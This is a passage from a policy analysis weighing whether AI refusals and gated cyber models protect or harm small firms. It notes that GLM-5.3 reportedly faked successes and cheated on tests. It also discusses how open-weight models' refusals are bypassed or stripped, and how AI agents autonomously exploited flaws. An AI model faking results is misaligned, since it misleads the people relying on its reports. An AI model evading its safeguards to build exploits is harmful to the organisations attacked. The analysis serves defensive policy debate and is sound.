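VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has a much longer median because it also counts old flaws that attackers only start using months or years later. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives enough detail to estimate how much fast patching helps. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used about 116 of them (23%) by the day of publication. About 200 flaws in all reached the list within 31 days of publication. If those 200 include the 116, the flaws divide roughly like this:

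- 23% were in use by publication day, before an ordinary firm could react;
- 17% came into use during the following month, so the speed of patching decided who was safe;
- 60% came into use later, so a firm that installed every update monthly would have been protected.

These shares are approximate, because the 31-day count covers newly published flaws while the 495 include older ones. They also count each flaw once, whether attackers use it against a single target or thousands of firms. Still, they suggest that a firm with no security staff can avoid most exploited flaws by updating every month, if updates exist.

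Many organisations are much slower than that. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws on the US government's list, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*), though neither company's figures are specific to small firms. By contrast, US government guidance now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

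It is less clear how much of the problem is due to AI. Vulnerabilities became the most common way into organisations of all sizes in Verizon's latest data, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Their data end in November 2025, before the strongest current models came out. Garrity's figures run to June 2026 and show no surge in early exploitation. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, apparently over periods of the same length. The number of published flaws grew much faster.

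Later events strengthen the reply. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an attack on print-management software that began on 31 August. According to the security company GreyNoise, one person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents started from an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and they eventually reached 395 in 48 countries. Half were schools, which often have as few security staff as a small firm. Even an organisation that patched everything within 14 days could have patched too late.

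Attackers may not need to wait for an announcement. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. In the PHP2Shell case, Amazon's decoy servers recorded exploit attempts 12 hours before the fix, several hours before CrowdSec blocked its first one.

A shorter interval makes fast patching more valuable, but it does not necessarily make the refused tasks more valuable to a small firm. If an update exists, the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm should install it, and a public model can help with that. If attackers are using a flaw that nobody else knows about, the employee has no exploit to validate. Validation helps mainly when a flaw is public but the firm has no update or cannot install one, as with the second PHP flaw.

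Validation could also help a firm decide which updates to install first. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier, and an employee with two free hours a week may not get through them all. But it takes less work to start with the flaws attackers are known to use, which are a small share of those published. The number VulnCheck added to its public list of such flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. After working through a list like this, the employee can deal with anything else that faces the internet. For a web shop, WordPress and its add-ons come before almost anything else, because website-building systems accounted for a third of the flaws VulnCheck added.

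### A bakery, a software company and a consultancy

Suppose a bakery has 12 employees, a card terminal from a payment company, accounts in a cloud service and a website maintained by a hosting company. It is likely to face problems such as a stolen email password, a fake invoice or a locked laptop with no backup. In the British survey, 33% of food and hospitality businesses noticed an attack, compared with 43% of all businesses. The bakery's owner might use a public model to check a suspicious message or learn how to turn on two-factor sign-in. The owner could go years without seeing a refusal and would have almost no use for a restricted cyber model.

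A software company with 100 employees has much more use for the refused tasks. In the information and communication sector, 63% of businesses noticed an attack, though only 81 such firms took part, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The company also has to protect its customers, since a flaw in its product lets an intruder into their systems. Its programmers can search their source code with a public model, but the model may refuse to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Without that proof, the team may put off the repair, as the PHP project did. The company can apply for verified access and has people who could use it, but until it gets approval, a refusal can delay a fix for every customer.

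Refusals affect small security consultancies most. Suppose one has eight employees and sells penetration tests to firms like the kitchen-equipment shop. Public models are designed to block much of its ordinary work, and a firm that small may not get approval to use a restricted model. Without approval, its staff have to work by hand or with an open-weight model, while an approved competitor can do the same work faster with a restricted one. The consultancy may then charge more per test or take on fewer clients.

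## What attackers can use, and what still restricts them

The critics' fourth claim is that refusals do not hold attackers back. Saxe bases this claim on open-weight models. An attacker who wants money from the kitchen-equipment firm could also misuse a hosted model, reach one through a stolen or falsely registered account, or use no AI at all.

### Attacks without AI

Refusals do little to stop several kinds of attack. A criminal who has bought an employee's password can simply log in. Exploits for many well-known flaws are public, and free scanning programs find servers that still lack the fix. A fake invoice takes only a believable email, and a request for a polite payment reminder contains nothing that would make a model refuse.

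In an early assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers with reconnaissance and deceiving people. A chatbot request for help with either task doesn't look much like hacking. Refusals matter more when an attacker needs AI to provide something they cannot produce or afford, such as an exploit for a new flaw or enough labour to attack hundreds of firms at once.

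### Hosted models and banned accounts

An attacker who uses Claude or ChatGPT gets a strong model without buying hardware, but has to get past trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff monitor for suspicious activity using detection tools and tips from partners, investigate it, and ban the accounts involved.

A banned user can come back with a new account under a false name, or with one stolen from a customer. This takes time and gives the provider more evidence to trace. The refusals also remain, because an ordinary customer's account has the ordinary filters. A stolen account with verified access would be far more useful to a criminal, which is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to require stronger sign-in from approved users.

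Anthropic's account bans show that many attackers use hosted models. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic prohibits this for all users, so its safeguards apparently let some of the work through before it banned the accounts.

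In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations by groups including suspected state-sponsored hackers, and how Claude's role changed from assistant to orchestrator. CyberScoop, a security news site, lists some of the cases: a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and break-ins linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data. The people in these cases used a monitored service, although Saxe expects attackers to avoid such services.

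The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers it describes may have had less reason to switch to open-weight models than attackers have now, because the models available for most of that time were weaker than today's. Some of those attackers may have switched since.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, except one case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. This may be because the stricter filters and gating worked, but Fable 5 was also open to the public for only about two of the nine months, so attackers had little time to misuse it and Anthropic had little time to catch them.

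Google's reports also cover tools from other companies. According to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), Google found in September that criminals and state groups were using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that both groups have also adopted multi-agent frameworks, in which several AI agents divide up an attack, to get through multi-stage break-ins faster. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports as its main finding that one such framework turned flaws into working attacks on real victims without human help.

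### Use that nobody sees

Providers can count misuse of their own services, but nobody knows how much misuse involves models that people run on their own machines. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, half through hosted models and half on their own machines, and providers catch one in five of the hosted users. The providers' reports would describe 100 attackers, all using hosted models, and would miss all 500 who ran models privately.

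An investigator who finds malware on the kitchen-equipment firm's server usually cannot tell which model helped to write it, or whether any did. So although the threat reports show that some attackers, including skilled ones, use hosted models, they cannot show what share of attackers do so, or how many gave up after a refusal and downloaded something else.

### Why a downloaded model's refusals do not last

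Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected it by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded files, which the user can change. Whoever runs a private copy decides whether to add any screening or monitoring.

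Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after releasing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Other people can pass on copies with the refusals already removed, so an attacker does not need to know how to remove them.

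Some attackers would not need to alter the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an unaltered copy of GLM-5.2 and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals of offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2's refusals thus seem to depend largely on whether a request states a malicious purpose, and an attacker has no reason to state one.

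### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in government tests

A model that refuses nothing is still of little use to an attacker if it cannot carry out the tasks an attack requires. AISI and CAISI tested this ability in two main ways.

ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used, tests models on 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any command on the target.

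The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
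| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that finished The Last Ones | None reported | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Most of these figures are from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 57% comes from CAISI's earlier report, in which GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

Kimi K3's entire 32% score came from partial progress, because it never took full control of a target. An attacker gains little from making a browser crash. On this evidence, an attacker with Kimi K3 in July 2026 still needed a human expert for the hardest part of writing a browser exploit, while the best American models could do that part about half the time.

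However, AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3 is weaker, but it may be more useful to an attacker without verified access, because a hosted model may refuse the attacker's requests.

The single completed run of The Last Ones is more worrying for small firms than its rarity suggests. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They caution that the simulation is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route built in by its designers. A firm with 40 employees and nobody watching the alarms at night is much closer to these conditions than a bank is, though its network may not contain a route that an attacker can follow.

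A success rate of one in ten would be enough for someone who attacks in bulk. An attacker who targeted 100 firms as exposed as the simulated network could expect to succeed against ten of them. The rate is very uncertain, because with one success in ten runs the true figure could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The AI security lab Irregular found the same progress from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one suite, while Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks. Neither model achieved a verified result on a harder set of tasks.

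### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai attributes all the gains to further training of the same base model and reports results on exploitation tests more than double those of GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the model's files for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because it found the model so good at hacking.

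The delay did not produce effective safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They also found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended gating, but other testers' results support their assessment of its capabilities. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

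In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3 on the widely used Firefox browser. Firefox's makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so in the meantime anyone can study the fix to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking at most 48 hours for each.

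No provider's safeguards interfered, including those on Z.ai's own hosted service. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would.

In the same experiment, similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed on 27 October. The same kind of attack should be harder now, though Ament and colleagues expect stronger open-weight models to make it easier again. One such model may be Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files were due out in early November.

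The kitchen-equipment firm cannot remove this danger by patching, because there is no update to install during the gap. The danger also weakens the argument that gating gives defenders more time, because attackers with a weaker model can learn where to look from every fix that defenders publish.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures the lag by finding an older hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. In the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI is less confident in the second result because it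 has far fewer networks than tasks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, based on an Epoch AI index that combines several tests.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
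| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last row casts doubt on whether the gap is steadily closing, but it does not prove that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Saxe's phrase "a few months" is a fair description of the gap either way.

But models can improve a lot in a few months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 did so once a little over three months later. By then, AISI had begun building harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no planned route for the attacker. OpenAI's two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a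 flagship only months earlier, never broke in.

An attacker limited to open-weight models is therefore much further behind than the lag in months suggests, at least against well-defended targets. If the lag stays between four and seven months, the leading models will keep that advantage until about the middle of 2027. AISI does not treat its estimate as a forecast, because open-weight developers might or might not repeat the most recent jumps. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warns that the progress of the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

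### Hardware and running costs

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia data-centre processors. An attacker can rent these too, or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. Renting gives up some privacy, because the host could in principle monitor its customers, but nobody stopped the Firefox experiment.

The prices would deter few criminals. AISI estimated the cost of one full-length attempt at a simulated network from the developers' list prices:

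| Model | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap partly at the expense of skill, as it got less far into the network than GLM-5.2 did.

Preparing an attack can cost much more than running it. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on their Firefox work, but the successful attacks on six versions cost only about $1,000 each in computing, or some $6,000 in total. Much of the rest went on building a realistic test environment and on early trials. A criminal group could probably spend less by copying what others had learned, but an amateur with little money could not easily repeat the project.

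Hardware is still a bigger burden for defenders than for attackers. The kitchen-equipment firm would need a large private model perhaps once in several years, after a break-in. A criminal group can use the same rented machines against new victims every day and recover the cost from the few that pay.

### From a flaw to a payment

A criminal makes no money from a working exploit alone. To profit from the Firefox attack, the attacker would still have to lure the right people to the page, find something valuable among their files or saved logins, and use it before the victim or the bank noticed. A ransomware attack takes longer because the intruder has to move through the network, find and disable the backups, lock the files, negotiate with the victim and collect the payment without being caught.

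AI models can do some of the work of an attack, and The Last Ones tests part of that work. They help less with tasks that depend on other people, such as laundering the payment or finding a partner who will not cheat. A beginner who has an exploit but lacks such contacts may end up selling it to a criminal who has them.

A model's reliability also matters to attackers. In Irregular's separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it reached some of its results. An attacker who cannot check the output may not notice that an agent has faked a success or strayed into a system that raises an alarm.

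For small firms, the cost of an attack may matter more than whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Suppose a break-in at a firm like the kitchen-equipment shop has a 5% chance of bringing in $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $2,000 of a skilled criminal's time, the criminal loses money and will look for a bigger target. If AI agents cut the cost to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $800, and thousands of small firms become worth attacking. The Next Web sums up the cases in Anthropic's September report as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", and cheaper attacks can still endanger a firm whose main protection was being too small to bother with.

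### Novices, criminal groups and states

Refusals slow novices the most. Someone who has never written an exploit is likely to start with a familiar chatbot, and may stop when it refuses or when the provider closes the account. Novices also have the most trouble telling a working answer from a useless one. But the protection refusals offer is weakening, because a novice can now use a capable open-weight model through a website without installing anything. Ament and colleagues designed their setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and met no refusals. However, they had expert knowledge and a large budget, so their result does not show that a novice could do the same. The undergraduates in Anthropic's report are better evidence that people outside established groups can produce exploits with AI, although students who set out to do this were probably not beginners.

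Criminal groups can work around most refusals. They can rent hardware, buy accounts and hire people with the skills they lack, and many of their methods never needed AI. The restrictions keep the strongest models from them for some months, which mainly protects well-defended targets. Against a firm with an unpatched server, an open-weight model or an old tool is often enough. Monitoring may hinder these groups more than refusals do, because a ban can interrupt an operation. Anthropic also shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. A group that values convenience will accept the risk of being banned or reported, as the people behind the ShinyHunters-linked break-ins apparently did.

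States depend least on any provider's permission because they have their own experts and computers, as Baloo's argument about elite hackers assumes. Some suspected state groups used Claude anyway, which suggests that hosted models save them time. Refusals may slow them down, and may deny them the newest abilities if their country has no equally strong model of its own. But a state that has chosen a particular victim can continue without AI.

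CyberScoop reports Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The test results do not support so strong a claim, because the open-weight models that anyone can use still fail at much of the hardest work. NCSC predicts more cautiously, in its assessment of the period to 2027, that AI tools are highly likely to give a wider range of state and non-state attackers the means to break in. The critics' fourth claim is therefore close to true for organised criminals who attack poorly defended firms, but too strong for novices and for attacks that only the newest models can carry out.

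## Whether refusals harm or protect smaller firms on balance

A refusal harms a small firm when it withholds help that the firm's staff or suppliers needed. Restrictions protect the firm when they lead an attacker to give up, or when a software maker uses a restricted model to fix a flaw before criminals find it. Most people in this dispute accept that all of these happen, but they disagree about how often and about who should bear the harm.

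### Saxe's case for wide release

Joshua Saxe wants providers to offer their strongest hosted models to everyone and to deal with criminals through monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He argues that the same model helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders are far more numerous, have more processors, and can check software with AI before they release it. In his view, skilled, well-funded attackers gain less because they can already break into any organisation they choose. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for a few years without transforming crime.

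In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe hopes there might eventually be a hundred AI agents finding and repairing flaws for every human security engineer. He concedes that a strong model isn't enough on its own, because someone has to turn it into a reliable product. He thinks this will happen if as many kinds of defenders as possible can use the models.

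The kitchen-equipment firm has no security engineer, so it would gain mainly through its suppliers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours giving defenders access first, concedes in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that many defenders lack the resources, expertise or incentives to use AI. Having more defenders than attackers helps only if the defenders use the tools.

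Saxe's point about skilled attackers also offers small firms little reassurance, because they have more to fear from someone with few skills who can suddenly attack hundreds of targets. He was writing on 1 July 2026, two months before one person's AI agents broke into 395 organisations through print-management software. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, are less optimistic than Saxe about the near term. Their *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a period of elevated risk in which attackers are likely to advance faster than defences can adapt. In a later interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Saxe still argued that AI had so far favoured defenders, but he expected states to retrain open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons.

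His proposal depends heavily on monitoring. If monitoring keeps most attackers away from hosted models, as he claims, refusals prevent very little. Anthropic's bans suggest he is only partly right, because hundreds of attackers used Claude despite the monitoring. But they also used it despite the refusals, so the bans do not show that refusing works better. Monitoring has a clear disadvantage for a small firm, because the provider may close the attacker's account only after the break-in.

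Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, although he accepts that attackers would benefit. He worries more about Chinese models running commands on servers across the democratic world. If American companies followed his advice, criminals would have better substitutes for hosted models, and refusals would protect small firms less than they do now.

### R Street and Baloo on who gets left out

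Ed Tarnowski argues against access tiers in *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), written for the R Street Institute. He says tiers tend to favor large, well-known firms, whether a company or a regulator chooses who gets access. He points out that Anthropic's first Glasswing partners were mostly such firms, and that many of them were also in the vetted group that first received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He also expects tiers to weaken competition, as companies spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of research.

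Tarnowski also argues that attackers already have comparable tools. He cites a test by the security company Aisle, which gave eight cheap models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight detected it, including a small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text). On CyberGym, a University of California, Berkeley test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

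Aisle's test was easier than the original task because the models were given the relevant code and did not have to search a whole operating system for it. The comparison also weakens Tarnowski's complaint, because if cheap public models can find nearly the same flaws as gated ones, a small firm loses little by not having the gated ones. To show that restrictions favour attackers, he would need evidence that attackers can use the substitutes more easily than defenders can. That is plausible for malware analysis, where a criminal can rent an open-weight model and the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm probably cannot run one. It is less plausible for checking source code, which public models now generally allow.

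Tarnowski's best example is a bank and an attacker with the same model. Only the bank can scan its private source code, and once it fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit that flaw again. A software company with 100 employees has the same advantage, but a bakery with no code of its own does not. Tarnowski wrote in June, when Anthropic was still choosing its partners, and Anthropic has since let small organisations apply.

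Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer at Aisle, told Help Net Security that policymakers should ask whether a security tool's total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage it gives attackers, rather than whether it could help an attacker, since almost any tool could. She compared this to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government weighs whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. She also said that the export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders.

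A policy can pass Baloo's test and still leave some firms worse off. If refusals prevented many attacks on bakeries and caused a few on software companies, total harm would fall, but the software companies could fairly complain. Baloo's worry about small organisations is this kind of complaint.

She also points out that relatively small teams maintain much of the software everyone depends on. If a refusal stops such a team from fixing a flaw, every firm that uses the software stays exposed. But wider access could also hurt these teams. Baloo says that AI-generated reports of flaws have overwhelmed open-source projects, and that the maintainer of Curl planned a month without reviewing them. If more people had strong models, they would probably send more reports. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) raises the opposite worry, that gating protects companies with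 compliance budgets while independent maintainers must cope with other people's automated searches. Both problems are reasons to give maintainers access early, whatever providers decide about everyone else.

### The providers' case for a head start

OpenAI said in August that it wanted to give trusted defenders its strongest models before attackers used AI on a large scale. Riley reports that Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September. IAPS developed the theory behind this approach in *Asymmetry by Design*, which advises developers to favour defenders even when they restrict a model most tightly.

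This argument holds even if attackers eventually get the same capability. If a browser maker uses the restricted model to find a flaw in May and criminals get an equally good model in November, the flaw should be fixed by then. Every firm that installs the update benefits, even a bakery that would never qualify to use the model.

Even if open-weight models lag restricted ones by only four to seven months, that gives a browser maker time to fix hundreds of flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that advances in open-weight models mean restriction no longer matters. A more practical problem with restriction is unauthorised access. Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos this way through one of Anthropic's vendors.

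The head start can also go to waste. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to develop and distribute a vaccine but does not cure anyone. In cybersecurity, someone has to decide which flaws matter, fix them and get the fixes to users. The last step is the weakest for small firms. If a firm installs an update four months late, it may have lost much of the head start.

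### A formula for the disagreement

A simple formula shows which facts would settle the dispute. It compares a firm's expected loss from attacks under today's restrictions with its expected loss under open release, in which hosted models would answer security requests from anyone.

- *h* is the share of attacks that would rely on hosted models under open release.
- *r* is the share of those attacks that go ahead anyway because the attacker switches to a substitute.
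- *u* is 1 for a firm that would use the refused help and 0 for one that would not. For a group of firms, it is the share that would use it.
- *d* is the rise in attacks' success rate at a firm that goes without the help.
- *g* is the fall in attacks' success rate because software makers with gated models fixed flaws early.

The change in expected loss is then:

(1 − *h*(1 − *r*)) × (1 + *ud*) × (1 − *g*) − 1

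A negative result means the restrictions protect the firm. As an invented example, suppose *h* is 0.4, *r* is 0.75, *d* is 0.2 and *g* is 0. Of every 100 attacks, 40 would have relied on a hosted model. Of these, 30 go ahead with a substitute and 10 do not happen, so 90 attacks remain.

If 5% of firms would have used the refused help, the average success rate rises by 1% (0.05 × 0.2), but the restrictions still cut the average loss by 9.1% (0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909). For a firm that would certainly have used the help, the success rate rises by 20%, so the restrictions raise its loss by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

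In a group of 1,000 firms that each expected to lose €1,000 a year, restrictions would reduce the losses of 950 firms by €100 each and increase the losses of the other 50 by €80 each. The group would save €91,000 a year. A provider that says restrictions protect small firms on average and a security consultancy that says they make it worse off could both be right.

The result is very sensitive to how many attackers switch:

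| Share of hosted-model attacks that switch (*r*) | Average firm (*u* = 0.05) | Firm that would use the help (*u* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −19.2% | −4.0% |
| 75% | −9.1% | +8.0% |
| 90% | −3.0% | +15.2% |
| 100% | +1.0% | +20.0% |

If every attacker switches, nobody gains from the restrictions, and the average loss rises by 1% because some firms still go without help. Tarnowski and Uren argue in effect that *r* is close to 100%. Saxe also thinks that *h* is very low. With the other example values unchanged, the average firm would be worse off under restrictions if *h* were below about 4%. Baloo's claim about small organisations implies that *d* is high. The providers' argument depends on *r* being well below 100% or *g* being large.

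### Which values have evidence behind them

Nobody has measured any of these five numbers. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems perform attack or defence tasks, or to track how their abilities change. The available evidence narrows the plausible range for some of the numbers more than for others.

The bans by Anthropic and the reports from Google show that *h* is above zero, but not how large it is, because nobody knows how many attacks involve private models or no AI at all. This evidence also comes from a period with restrictions, whereas *h* is the share of attacks that would use hosted models if there were no restrictions. Some people who have never tried hacking might start if a chatbot offered complete help. Their attacks also count towards *h*, and would probably have a low *r*, because beginners are the most likely to give up when a model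 refuses.

The evidence about *r* is better but indirect. Open-weight models can now build exploits, and the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 met no refusals. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, notes that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities. These cases show that attackers have a substitute, but not how many use it. An attacker who disguises the request and gets the answer from the hosted model also counts towards *r*, since the attack goes ahead. For organised criminals who attack unpatched servers, *r* may be close to 100%, in which case the refusals would give small firms little protection.

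The British government's survey provides a rough check on *u*. In the survey, 13% of businesses had a penetration test in the past year, and 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. If the two were unrelated, 4% of businesses would be in both groups, close to the 5% in the example. But they are probably related, because firms with more technical staff are likely to do both. AI use has also grown since the survey, and a firm might need help with malware without having ordered a penetration test. The true figure could therefore easily be 10% or more, but it is unlikely to be near 100%.

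The size of *d* is mostly a guess. OpenAI's completion test measures how many advanced requests the public model refuses, but not how many break-ins the missing answers would have prevented. A value of 0.2 looks high for an ordinary firm. According to Verizon, 26% of small-firm breaches began with a software vulnerability. If the refused help could prevent only breaches of this kind, they would have to rise from 26 to 46, or by 77%, for total breaches to rise from 100 to 120. A few refusals seem unlikely to cause such a large increase. A value of 0.2 is more plausible for a software company, whose main risk is a flaw in its own product.

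### Firefox and the value of early fixes

The benefit of early fixes, *g*, is the part of the providers' case that could matter most to firms with no security staff. Firefox offers the clearest evidence, because developers searched the same browser with successively stronger models:

| Model | Access | Vulnerabilities found in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | 22 in two weeks, 14 of them high severity |
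| Claude Mythos Preview | Gated | 271, fixed in Firefox 150 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Gated | 81 previously unknown, all high severity |

The Opus figures come from Anthropic, and the Mythos figure from The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic says the 14 serious flaws were almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70. GPT-6 Cyber therefore probably found more serious flaws in one campaign than Firefox's developers fixed in all of 2025.

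GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more severe than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This may be as useful as finding new flaws, because an underrated flaw can wait months for a repair, as PHP's memory problem did. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received OpenAI's reports, and Riley writes that it has shipped many of them.

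Other software has benefited too. *Daybreak* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to find and repair critical flaws in major browsers, network equipment and operating systems, including Linux. GPT-6 Cyber later reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. Maintainers can use such exploits to decide which repairs are urgent. The kitchen-equipment shop runs on a Linux server, so it may gain more from this work than from anything its employee could ask a restricted model to do.

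If *g* is 0.05, attacks succeed 5% less often. The expected loss of the firm that would have used the refused help then rises by 2.6% instead of 8%, and the average firm's loss falls by 13.6% instead of 9.1%. But 0.05 would be hard to reach. If only 26 of every 100 breaches begin with a software flaw, early fixes would have to prevent five of those 26, or almost one in five. The Firefox findings do not show that early fixes prevent that many. Attackers never use most of the vulnerabilities that researchers publish, and some of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found might have stayed unknown for years.

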